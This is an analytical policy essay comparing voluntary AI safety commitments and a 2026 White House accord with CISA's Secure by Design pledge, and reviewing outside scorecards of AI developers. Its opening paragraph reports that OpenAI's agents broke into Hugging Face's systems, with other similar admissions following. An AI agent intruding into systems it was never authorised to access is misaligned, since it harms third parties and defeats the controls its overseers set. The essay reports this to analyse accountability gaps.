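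The accord's wording about hacking is a response to recent events. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, and that other admissions of similar behaviour followed. Outsiders can notice a break-in more easily than most failures of AI safety, because it has a victim who may report it. But a break-in wouldn't necessarily prove that a company had broken the accord. The company promised robust controls meant to prevent hacking, and it could argue that they were robust but failed anyway.

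The audit is also limited to whether safeguards work as intended. Suppose a developer designs a filter to block nine in ten requests for help with nerve agents. An auditor who finds that it blocks nine in ten can accurately report that it works as intended, without considering whether it is acceptable to answer the tenth. Seoul-style thresholds are meant to settle that question, but the accord contains none. It also contains no promise to stop. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems, but National Law Review notes that the signatories did not agree what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious one. The committee could presumably let the company release the model while engineers worked on a repair.

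The signatories also left most details of the audit open. National Law Review finds no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence, how they should test, or whether anyone should publish the results. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The signatories state that the four layers will give their customers and the public confidence in the technology, but both groups may have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what the auditors found.

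Some of the accord may require little new work. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that many AI developers already have internal safety teams. A company with such a team could meet much of the second promise by changing the team's duties. Appointing independent auditors and setting up board committees would probably take more work for most of the companies.

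The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually fill some of these gaps. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Any joint promise to hold back a product faces this problem, because a court would have to decide whether competitors who agreed to delay their models were protecting the public or protecting one another from competition.

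In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. According to the National Law Review, the accord may matter more as a model for later regulation than for its current requirements.

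### Dates for the accord

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. Deadlines were added on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, gives the dates the White House announced afterwards.

- By 31 December 2026, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor. They also agreed to announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
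- By 31 January 2027, they committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

The wording is less strict for the board committee than for the auditor. A company whose committee first meets in March could say that it had aimed for January. The auditor has a clear deadline of New Year's Day, and outsiders could check whether companies met it if the companies named the firms they had hired. But the dates come from a White House statement, and the companies did not add them to the text they signed.

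According to the White House statement, the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety". This may be a bigger task than in the accord, where the auditor assesses only whether the company's controls work as intended. If the companies accept the broader description, the auditor in the nerve-agent example could object that nine in ten is not enough.

Before the December meeting, OpenAI had already announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a post of 16 November, that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. They were Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that this work supports its commitments under the accord. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), some researchers said the access was narrower than the company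 had promised.

The government's role is still small. According to Crowell & Moring, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The accord does not assign an agency to supervise the signatories. The December meeting shows that officials can still ask the companies for dates, as CISA could ask software makers for progress reports, but they would have to rely on persuasion or publicity if a company missed a date.

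### The AI promises and the software pledge side by side

| | Secure by Design pledge, 2024 | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Seven goals, most with examples of how to meet them; no minimum improvement | Eight promises, from bounties for reporting weaknesses to very broad aims | A detailed list of what a framework must contain; each company sets its own thresholds | Four layers of control; no testing methods or standards for auditors |
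| Deadline | One year from the day a company signs | None | The Paris summit of February 2025, for the framework | None in the text; the White House later announced dates in December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Public reporting | Progress on each goal where the company has made some | A report on each significant new model in scope; none on most other promises | The framework and how the company carries it out, with exceptions | None |
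| Named verifier | None | None, though outside experts help to test models | None; companies explain what part outsiders play, if any | An independent auditor, which each company chooses |
| Penalty | None | None | None | None |

None of the four texts includes a penalty, but a promise may still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), another law firm's briefing, notes that voluntary commitments like the accord can, over time, shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign. That could matter in a negligence case, where a court asks how a reasonably careful company would have behaved.

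The software pledge has more concrete goals and clearer time limits. Its best goal is a vulnerability disclosure policy. The nearest AI equivalent is the promise to offer bounties for reports of weaknesses, but a developer can keep that promise without saying whether it will sue the people who send the reports. The pledge also includes figures that readers can compare from year to year, such as the share of customers who use MFA. None of the three AI texts contains a similar promise, such as one to monitor a larger share of what a developer's models do inside the company and publish that share at the start and end of the year.

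The AI texts are stricter about what a company must do when its product is dangerous. Under CISA's pledge, the imaginary payroll company could knowingly release a new version of its service with the SQL injection flaw, as long as it was making a good-faith effort towards the goals. A promise modelled on the Seoul commitments would require it to hold back that version until it had fixed the flaw. The software pledge also has no equivalent of the accord's independent auditor and board committee.

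Some of this difference comes from the products. Engineers have known for years how to prevent SQL injection, so CISA could ask companies to do so. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to make a frontier model safe, so a developer can more honestly promise to look for danger and stop if it finds too much. But this doesn't explain why the AI commitments are so vague about ordinary tasks. Developers know how to restrict access to model weights, hire an auditor and publish a report, and in 2023 they could have promised to do all three by a fixed date.

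## What software makers reported

Under CISA's pledge, companies are to publish their progress, so a first check is to count how many have. Six months after the launch, The Record counted 248 signatories, and Jack Cable of CISA knew of "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports that showed measurable progress. That is about 6% of signatories if each report came from a different company. Even if all of those companies were among the 68 that signed at the launch, fewer than a quarter of that group had reported.

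Cable said the reports had exceeded his expectations. But Bugcrowd, which had also signed the pledge, wrote that many signatories had yet to share tangible progress, and called this a "troubling accountability gap". Bugcrowd sells disclosure programmes to companies that want to meet the pledge, so it has something to gain from the complaint. None of the companies that had not shared progress was late, because the first deadlines were still six months away.

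By June 2025, the pledge year had ended for the 68 companies in CISA's launch announcement. CISA's progress page then linked to reports from at least five of them, or about 7%. It linked to reports from about ten companies in all, which is under 4% of the 267 listed in CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, but some of those 267 signed later and still had time left. ITPro counted more than 180 signatories at about the end of July 2024, and *CISA's Secure By Design* (Cobb, 2024) found 199 that September, so up to about 80 companies signed after July.

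Even that figure is too low, because the page is incomplete. Microsoft and Trend Micro signed at the launch and published reports, but the page lists neither. Adding them brings the share to 10%. The page also omits Okta and Sophos, which described their progress to The Record, and Tenable and Vanta, which Bugcrowd praises for detailed public updates. The real share is probably well above 10%, but nobody seems to have published a full count.

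Some companies' links on the page cover only one or two of the seven goals. The only link for Amazon's cloud division, AWS, leads to an announcement about MFA. Ivanti's two links lead to its disclosure policy and to the news that it is now authorized to issue its own CVEs. A customer who wanted to know whether either company had improved its patching would have to look elsewhere. Cable had expected the page to expose companies that published nothing, but it can do that only if its list of companies that did publish is complete.

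The number of signatories is a little uncertain. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) gives 367 and attributes the figure to CISA. Bright Defense sells reviews of software suppliers and presents the list as a reason to carry one out. The pledge stayed open, so the count could have grown from 267 in late 2024 to 367. But the two numbers differ by only one digit, so 367 could also be a typo, and CISA's pledge page in January 2026 said only "hundreds of companies". Until someone confirms 367 on CISA's own list, 267 is the safer figure.

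### What CISA planned to publish

Cable told The Record that CISA intended to publish its own reports on the pledge. The agency was collecting data on signatories' CVE records and disclosure policies, and planned to add lessons from what the companies had published. Cable also wanted a civil-society organisation to judge the companies' progress, because he did not want CISA, which had created the pledge, to be "both the convener and the arbiter".

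Neither CISA's report nor the independent assessment seems to have appeared. The progress page did appear, but it consists of links and disclaimers. In Easterly's later post on the programme, CISA said that "more and more companies" were reporting good progress, a phrase that doesn't specify how many. CISA had considered extending the pledge in its second year by requiring companies to give up some of the "bad practices" on a new government list, but in January 2026 the pledge still had its original seven goals.

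CISA probably knows more than it has published. In July 2024 it began monthly meetings where a couple of companies at a time presented their work on one of the goals, usually to about 150 people. Attendees could not reveal afterwards who had said what. Cable said the aim was for specialists to be candid and learn from one another, and he thought the presentations had gone beyond "the standard talking points". The meetings may well help engineers fix problems such as failing automatic updates, but they don't help customers find out which companies have those problems.

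Without a verdict from CISA or anyone else, customers have to read the companies' reports for themselves.

### Multi-factor authentication

Some of the largest numbers in these reports measure effort. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts work on the company's security programme at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. Microsoft began that programme six months before the pledge, and part of it concerns the company's own systems and staff. CIO Dive reports that about 92% of Microsoft employees' productivity accounts used phishing-resistant MFA. That is a good result, but it doesn't show customers whether Microsoft is meeting the pledge, which is about MFA in the products a company sells.

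To show convincing progress on the MFA goal, a company would report the share of a product's customers who use MFA at the start and end of the year. Companies have mostly publicised weaker evidence.

AWS told The Record that nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in MFA for the first time since April 2024. To judge that figure, a reader would need to know how many customers AWS had, since 700,000 is 70% of one million but 3.5% of 20 million. A reader would also need the number for the year before, because some of the 700,000 were probably new customers, who would have enrolled for the first time in any year. The count starts slightly too early, since AWS signed the pledge in May. Better evidence is that in July 2024 AWS began requiring administrator accounts to use MFA to sign in, a kind of change CISA accepts as proof of progress.

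Okta's figure of 91% of administrators has the denominator that AWS left out, but it covers only one date, so it doesn't show whether the share rose or fell. Microsoft's report on its first year under the pledge has the same problem. Microsoft reported that almost 50% of users who contribute code on GitHub, its code-sharing site, had MFA turned on, but it gave no starting figure. The report mentions an update that GitHub published in April 2024, which might contain one.

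Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data, made a claim that is much easier to test. When it signed the pledge, it promised "specific, measurable actions", and it later announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025. Showing users a reminder banner would not meet that promise, and any customer could check it without statistics by trying a password-only login that December.

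Trend Micro was further behind but open about it. Its report gives the status of each goal as of December 2024. Customers of its main platform still had to turn on MFA themselves, and the company planned to make it the default in 2025. It marked the goal "On Track", though it could have claimed success because the option already existed.

Cloudflare (2025) offered the weakest kind of evidence when it described new login options as progress on MFA. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had added logins through Apple and Google accounts. These can help customers whose Google account has MFA, because it then protects their Cloudflare login too, but they add no second proof of identity if the Google account has only a password. A company can also add an option that few customers use.

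### Patches

Fortinet turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices. Its security chief, Carl Windsor, told The Record that this "has measurably increased the uptake of security patches by customers", but his statement didn't include a figure. In its one-year report, Microsoft also claimed "measurable increases in the installation of security patches" without giving an overall figure.

The number matters because the pledge sets no minimum improvement. Suppose automatic updates raise the share of a company's devices patched within a month from 30% to 35%. A month after a patch's release, an attacker who has studied it to learn what it fixes can still use the flaw against 65% of the devices.

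Microsoft's best figure is for Hotpatch, a feature that installs Windows security updates without restarting the computer. Microsoft says Hotpatch cuts required restarts from 12 a year to four, and the time organisations take to adopt security updates by 60%. The second figure is close to what customers want to know, because attackers can exploit a flaw until the update is installed. But Microsoft doesn't give the delays themselves, so the 60% could be a fall from ten days to four or from 50 days to 20. It also doesn't explain whom it compared. If it compared organisations that chose Hotpatch with those that didn't, some of the difference may be because careful organisations both choose such features and patch quickly.

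Trend Micro lists update features such as automatic downloads and the ability to send an update to a few machines first, but not how many customers use them. The company also reports that many customers still run its software on their own machines, often because of regulations or privacy concerns, and that it can't patch those machines for them as it can its cloud services.

### Vulnerability classes

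Cloudflare published some of the best figures for this goal. *Demonstrating reduction of vulnerability classes*, by Pulla, Trishna and Lilly, reports that in the second half of 2024 the company reduced "secrets" in its code by 79% compared with the previous quarter. Secrets are passwords or keys that programmers type directly into a program, where anyone who can read the code can copy them. The paper also reports a 44% reduction in potential SQL injection and code injection flaws.

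Cloudflare uses a program that scans code for patterns that often lead to a flaw, such as user input going straight into a database command. Its security team wrote new rules for the scanner and at first only recorded what each rule caught. Once a rule raised few enough false alarms, the team had the scanner block any code that broke it, stopping the process that turns code into a working product until someone fixed the code.

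This goes well beyond the "actions taken towards enabling" a reduction that the pledge requires. But it's hard to tell how much safer Cloudflare's products became. Pulla and colleagues don't give the counts behind the percentages, so the 79% could be a fall from 100 secrets to 21 or from 10,000 to 2,100. Cloudflare also used its own scanner to identify potential flaws, while its security team was changing the scanner to raise fewer false alarms.

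Suppose a scanner reports 1,000 potential injection flaws, of which 500 are real and 500 are false alarms. If the security team improves the rules and 440 of the false alarms disappear, the total falls by 44%, to 560, although nobody has fixed anything. There's no reason to think this is what happened at Cloudflare, whose team also blocked faulty code, but an outsider couldn't rule it out as part of the explanation. Cloudflare could check by running the final version of its scanner on its code from the start and end of the year, and publishing both counts.

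Trend Micro said it aimed to reduce three classes of vulnerability by 50% in 2025, although CISA hadn't asked for a target. The classes were SQL injection, cross-site scripting and a flaw in how programs follow links to files. Outsiders can partly check the result, because Trend Micro runs a large bounty programme that publishes notices of the flaws researchers find, including those in Trend Micro's own products. The counts would still depend on how hard researchers looked each year.

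Microsoft's report describes work such as a standard login library that all its applications must use and new code in Rust, but it reports no fall in any class of vulnerability in its own products. Its figures under this heading are for other people's software. A GitHub team helped secure more than 75 automated workflows in open-source projects and disclosed more than 90 vulnerabilities.

Automox, which sells software for managing and patching computers, gave the weakest account. It says in its progress report that it is working on "architecture improvements" that aim to reduce entire classes of vulnerabilities, but it never names a class. Under this goal, the only definite choice the pledge asks a company to make is which class to work on. Unless Automox names one, nobody can check next year whether that class has shrunk.

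### Default passwords and logs

Trend Micro reports that all its products require a unique, strong password during installation. Anyone who installs one can check this in a few minutes. Automox says it has "always" blocked default passwords, but a new customer can only check whether it does now. Neither company had to publish a count of products with default passwords, because each says it has none.

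In its first progress report, Fortinet listed the end of default passwords among "recent efforts" that showed significant progress on the pledge. The Record, which spoke to the company for its six-month article, listed it among the goals Fortinet had met before signing. Both could be right if Fortinet made the change shortly before May 2024, but a reader of the company's report could easily think the change happened during the pledge year. A date beside each claim would have prevented that misreading.

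The section of Microsoft's report on MFA and "default password management" is about letting people sign in without any password. That may be a better idea in the long run, but the section doesn't answer whether any Microsoft product still ships with a default password.

For the goal on evidence of intrusions, most companies described what customers can do now but said little about what had improved. Trend Micro marks the goal "Completed" and says that its cloud products can keep logs for up to six months. Customers can compare that with CISA's example of six months at no extra charge, but "up to" doesn't specify which products keep logs for less time. Automox gives its logs to all customers for free. Okta did report a change, telling The Record that it had increased the number of security events it records, but it didn't give figures. Microsoft told The Record that it had finished improvements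 to customers' logs that it had announced in October 2023. That may be the best evidence for this goal, since customers can compare the announcement with the logs they now receive.

### What outsiders can measure without the companies' help

A disclosure policy is public, so customers can check it against the four conditions in the pledge. Trend Micro has had such a policy since 2017 and added a sentence about legal action after signing the pledge. Anyone could confirm this change by comparing the old and new versions.

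Trend Micro says it has a "general policy not to pursue or recommend legal action" against responsible researchers who report flaws in good faith. A general policy can have exceptions, so a cautious researcher would prefer an unqualified promise. But because the policy is published, readers can find this problem and raise it with the company, which they can't do with an unpublished figure for patching.

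Microsoft's report is less clear on this goal. It describes what a good disclosure policy contains, then says that the company's machine-readable CSAF files provide a way to report flaws and authorise public testing. CSAF is a format for publishing notices about known vulnerabilities, so a researcher would need to read Microsoft's policy to find out whether it permits a particular test.

Cloudflare took the more useful approach of publishing its rules. Its *Vulnerability transparency* sets out how the company handles reports of flaws and when it issues a CVE. Outsiders can compare these rules with what Cloudflare does when the next flaw is found.

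Bugcrowd says its data show that more companies are adopting disclosure policies, but it gives no figure. Someone could produce one by visiting the websites of all 267 signatories and counting how many policies meet each condition. At ten minutes a website, this would take a little over a week of full-time work. CISA said it was gathering this kind of data but hasn't published the result.

Claims about CVE records are even easier to verify, because anyone can download the records and check them by computer for missing fields. Microsoft reports that every CVE record for its products now contains both CWE and CPE codes. Trend Micro says it has included both in every new record since November 2024.

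The CNA Scorecard, an outside project described by Socket, rates the organisations that issue CVEs on how completely they fill in their records. Many of these organisations are software makers that issue CVEs for their own products. For years the US government's National Vulnerability Database added missing details, but that work slowed and the gaps became easier to see. The scorecard covered more than 23,000 records from 7 February to 7 August 2025. The average score was 77.4% overall and 89.8% for recording the type of mistake behind each vulnerability.

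These averages can't show whether signatories kept their promise, because they cover every organisation that issues CVEs, including those that didn't sign. The period also begins nine months after the launch, so there is no earlier score for comparison. A complete record can still be wrong, too. If a company gave every flaw the same vague CWE code, its records would have no gaps, but its customers would learn nothing from the codes. However, anyone could match the scorecard's ratings of individual companies to CISA's list of signatories, and could use the underlying records, which go back many years, to work out each company's score for the year before it signed.

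CISA became less strict about part of this goal. Cable told The Record that the CWE code was by far the highest priority after issuing the CVE, and that standards for identifying the affected software had "some room to improve". A signatory that provides complete CWE codes but incomplete CPE codes therefore falls short of the pledge's wording, but has probably done what CISA cared about most.

### Reports after the first year

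A single report at the end of a year is hard to judge, partly because a company can choose afterwards which achievements to mention. Sophos made such selective reporting harder by publishing dated plans for each of the seven goals in 2024. They included a feature, due by September 2025, that would let customers schedule automatic updates to Sophos's firewall. The company's security chief, Ross McKerchar, told The Record that it would add more logging by the following July.

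At the six-month mark, McKerchar said that Sophos had met the "core requirements" of all seven goals. In July 2025, according to Bright Defense, Sophos reported progress but said it had not fully achieved every goal. Both statements can be true, because the pledge's requirements are low enough for a company to meet them while missing more demanding plans of its own. A customer learns more from the second statement, because Sophos had already said what it would do and by when.

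Fortinet also published a second account of its progress in December 2024 (Fortinet, 2024). In November 2025 its security chief wrote another article, *CISA's 'Secure by Design' Pledge* (Windsor, 2025), acknowledging that secure-by-design practices were neither mandatory nor uniformly applied across the industry, and that customers did not fully understand them.

Sophos published its next update, *Secure by Design in practice* (McKerchar, 2026), in July 2026, more than a year after the pledge had stopped requiring anything of the launch companies. The company replaced its single annual report with a separate one for each product, starting with the firewall because devices at the edge of a network are especially attractive to attackers. Separate reports suit customers better than a company-wide one, since a hospital that has bought a firewall needs to know about that firewall. Sophos has yet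 to publish the reports on its other products.

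## What outside reviewers found at AI companies

Most information about the software pledge comes from the companies that signed it, while AI developers have had more outside scrutiny. University researchers scored the companies that signed the White House commitments, a non-profit scored the frameworks that followed the Seoul summit, and a panel of experts grades the leading developers about twice a year.

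### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues, who worked at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, scored all 16 signatories in four steps.

1. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, using the wording of the commitments. Each promise produced between two and seven.
2. They collected what each company had published about its own AI by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and bounty rules. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.
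3. To find documents they had missed, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about every company and indicator, and read the pages it linked to.
4. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator as 1 or 0, with a source and a quotation for each score. The whole team settled the disagreements.

Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship at the end of 2024.

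Wang and colleagues also published their search scripts, their sources and a reason for every score, so anyone could repeat the exercise with newer documents. But a second team might get somewhat different results. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, compared with the roughly half expected if both had scored by coin toss. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

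The promise to protect model weights shows how the method works. Its text asks for three things, so it became three indicators:

- Does the company keep the weights in a suitably secure environment?
- Does it have a programme to detect insiders who might steal them?
- Does it limit access to staff whose jobs require it?

Anthropic scored two out of three. It had described how it protects its weights, such as with two-person controls, and its policy mentioned an insider-risk programme. It missed the third point because the policy discussed access-management tools but didn't specifically apply them to the weights. A company that takes the first two precautions probably takes the third too, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what the company had written. OpenAI and Microsoft also scored two, while Amazon and Google scored one each.

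The paper gives two different averages for this promise. The average is 17% in the abstract, with eleven companies at zero, and 23% in the full score table, with ten at zero. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has zero in the first average and full marks in the second. In both versions, most signatories had published nothing that earned a point.

Companies scored an average of 53% across all 30 indicators, whichever score for Palantir is right. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the others had signed at least 15 months before.

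### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Adobe, for example, said its own staff try to make its image generator misbehave, but it scored zero for internal red-teaming because it didn't make clear which risks they test. Amazon said it had tested its Nova models with staff and outsiders, but it scored zero for reporting on that testing because it hadn't published the results.

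Companies that scored zero on the model weight indicators could probably have published something without putting their weights at risk, since at least one company met each of the three indicators. They still have a fair defence, because they never promised to publish how they protect the weights and a detailed description could help a thief.

This defence doesn't apply to the promise to report publicly on new models, because companies can only keep that promise by publishing. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which helps to sell them, but only five published the results of safety evaluations. OpenAI had the highest overall score but missed the points for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses.

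Even here, a zero doesn't quite prove that a company broke its promise. One of the first seven companies could argue that the promise didn't cover its flagship model because the model fell short of the industry's frontier. That argument is weaker for the eight companies that joined in September 2023, because by then the White House had changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

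Points can also overstate what a company has done. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Anthropic received all four points for watermarks because it makes no models that produce pictures or recordings. Companies in its position raised the average for that promise to 92%, from 84% among the eight companies whose models produce such material.

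Some scores depend on how the researchers divided a promise into indicators. Companies can keep the bounty promise in either of two ways, but Wang and colleagues scored each as a separate indicator. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta had only added AI systems to an existing bounty programme, so they scored 50%, though on a plain reading they had kept the promise. If either action were enough, half of the 16 companies would have kept it, but the average score for this promise is 34%.

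The overall score also gives more weight to promises with more indicators. Public reporting has seven and bounties have two, so a company that writes thorough reports can make up for having no bounty programme, as IBM did. If all eight promises counted equally, IBM's score would fall from 53% to 44%, and the average for all companies would fall to 49%. Neither method is obviously wrong, so a difference of a few points between two companies doesn't mean much.

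### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

The Seoul promise to publish a frontier safety framework is easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six others had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung appear in neither group, so between 60% and 70% of signatories had published a framework by late 2025.

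Fewer may have published on time, since xAI released the final version of its framework six months after the Paris deadline.

The newest evidence, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers seven of the twenty signatories and uses information up to 3 June 2026. Five of the seven had frameworks, but Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none almost 16 months after the deadline. Nobody seems to have checked all twenty again, so twelve remains the latest full count.

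Mistral may have a framework that the public can't read. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Such a framework would be useful to regulators, but Mistral promised at Seoul to publish one.

### How good the frameworks are

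Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risks, then graded the twelve frameworks. They read only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish far more than small ones and could score higher for that reason alone. The same problem may affect the White House scores, where the six highest-scoring companies include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

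They used 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

- finding risks;
- deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it;
- reducing risk;
- deciding who is responsible and who checks their work.

A framework could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored the fourth, and two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. As in the White House study, the researchers published the quotations and reasons behind each score.

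One criterion is whether a framework defines the most risk the company will accept in each area. A company could set this limit as a number of deaths for biological risks and an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, or describe a scenario it would not tolerate. Many frameworks instead use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk.

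The researchers also gave less credit for flexible wording. A company that says it "may consider" pausing development scores lower than one that promises to pause, because nobody can tell in advance what the first company will do.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42 came third with 24%, though the paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less. The companies did badly on preparing for unknown risks and for loss of control over a model, and some had weakened their promises in later versions.

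The standard behind these low scores is very demanding. Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices over decades, often after accidents, while the first AI frameworks are only a few years old. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and call their criteria an aspirational benchmark.

They therefore added a more forgiving comparison, called the peer ceiling. They took the highest score any of the twelve companies received on each criterion, then calculated what a company would score if it matched all of them. Suppose there were only two criteria, and one company scored 75% and 10% while another scored 25% and 50%. Their averages would be about 43% and 38%, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average about 63%.

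For the real frameworks, the peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median. This weakens the excuse that the standard is impossible to meet, since every promise counted in the 54% already appears in at least one company's framework. It doesn't show that one company could easily keep all of them at once.

The gap is widest for the group about responsibility, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Companies could close much of it without new science, for example by appointing a senior executive responsible for risk, a role that only Anthropic described in detail. They could also involve internal auditors, a measure on which seven of the twelve companies scored zero. The White House accord now asks its signatories for something similar.

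The ceiling is only 39% for deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Copying competitors would help less there, because none of them has written that part very well yet.

### Why a good framework doesn't prove good conduct

A framework's score measures what a company has promised, and the company may do more or less than that. For example, a developer that describes annual safety audits in detail in its framework but never holds one would score higher than a developer that holds them every year but doesn't mention them.

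Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. This omission did not affect xAI's score, because the researchers took each framework at face value.

The scores also don't measure whether a company has promised the right things. A developer could set a clear threshold that is far too high and earn credit for its clarity. It could also promise an outside audit and then hire an auditor who knows little about AI. The researchers say that detecting such problems would require access to companies' internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work.

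SaferAI's ratings have a narrower focus, which changes how some companies rank. They put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with 21% against 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project that scores safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Meta's framework has more explicit promises about working out how harm could happen and about monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The broader reviews also count other work, such as published safety research. The SaferAI score is therefore the better guide to which company has written the firmer promise, but it is less useful for deciding which company is safer.

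### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies, with 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered the evidence, mostly from public sources, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

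Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed, and Mistral came last. The companies did worst on their plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities, and none received more than a D+ in that category.

Unlike the other two studies, the index includes the results of safety tests that outside organisations, such as Stanford University, run on the models themselves. These results are closer to outcome measures than anything in a company's framework, although some of the reviewers thought that passing the tests showed little more than "basic functionality". Gray Swan, a safety startup, has since launched a tracker devoted to this kind of testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

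The reviewers also found that almost no company has a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers. The same concern about independence applies to auditors under the White House accord.

However, the index is a poor guide to whether a company kept a particular promise. Its indicators include military work, whistleblower protection and support for an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, none of which the companies promised at the White House or in Seoul. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey. The grades are harder to reproduce than those of the other two studies, because reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

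The institute decided not to grade companies on what they spend to protect their model weights, saying it can't assess this because they rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues recorded the same lack of disclosure as zeros. I prefer the institute's approach for judging how secure the companies are, and the zeros for judging how much the public can check.

### How companies answered

Mistral objected to its last place, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a report from the news agency AFP. The company says the index isn't suited to the way it develops models. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep theirs closed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey and received no answer.

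Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. A company can't monitor how people use a model on their own computers, for instance, so a review that rewards monitoring will favour closed models. But this doesn't explain why Mistral has no published framework, since Nvidia also releases open models and has published one.

Companies could answer the survey before the reviewers graded them. Anthropic told the institute that most of the policies and safeguards in its framework were fully in operation. The institute lists Meta's framework the same way, and lists those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still being put into practice. This information helps show how far companies' conduct falls short of their promises, but the institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true.

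### Why the scores can't be set side by side

This table shows how the three reviews scored some of the same companies.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
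| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

The percentages can be compared within a column but not across a row, because the columns measure different things. Microsoft's 73% for its White House promises is the share of 30 questions on which its own documents earned a "yes", and one adequate document was often enough. Its 18% for its Seoul promises measures how closely its framework resembles risk management in industries such as nuclear power. A framework that mentioned all 65 practices with few details might score only 25% on that measure, but could get full marks on a yes-or-no test.

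Two reviews of the same subject can produce very different scores. For its section on frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but its own reviewers did the grading. They gave Anthropic a B-, while SaferAI had given it 34%, which would be an F at most American schools. Anthropic replaced its framework between the two reviews, but reviewers criticised the new version as a retreat, so I doubt the change explains the higher grade. The institute's reviewers probably used a more lenient scale.

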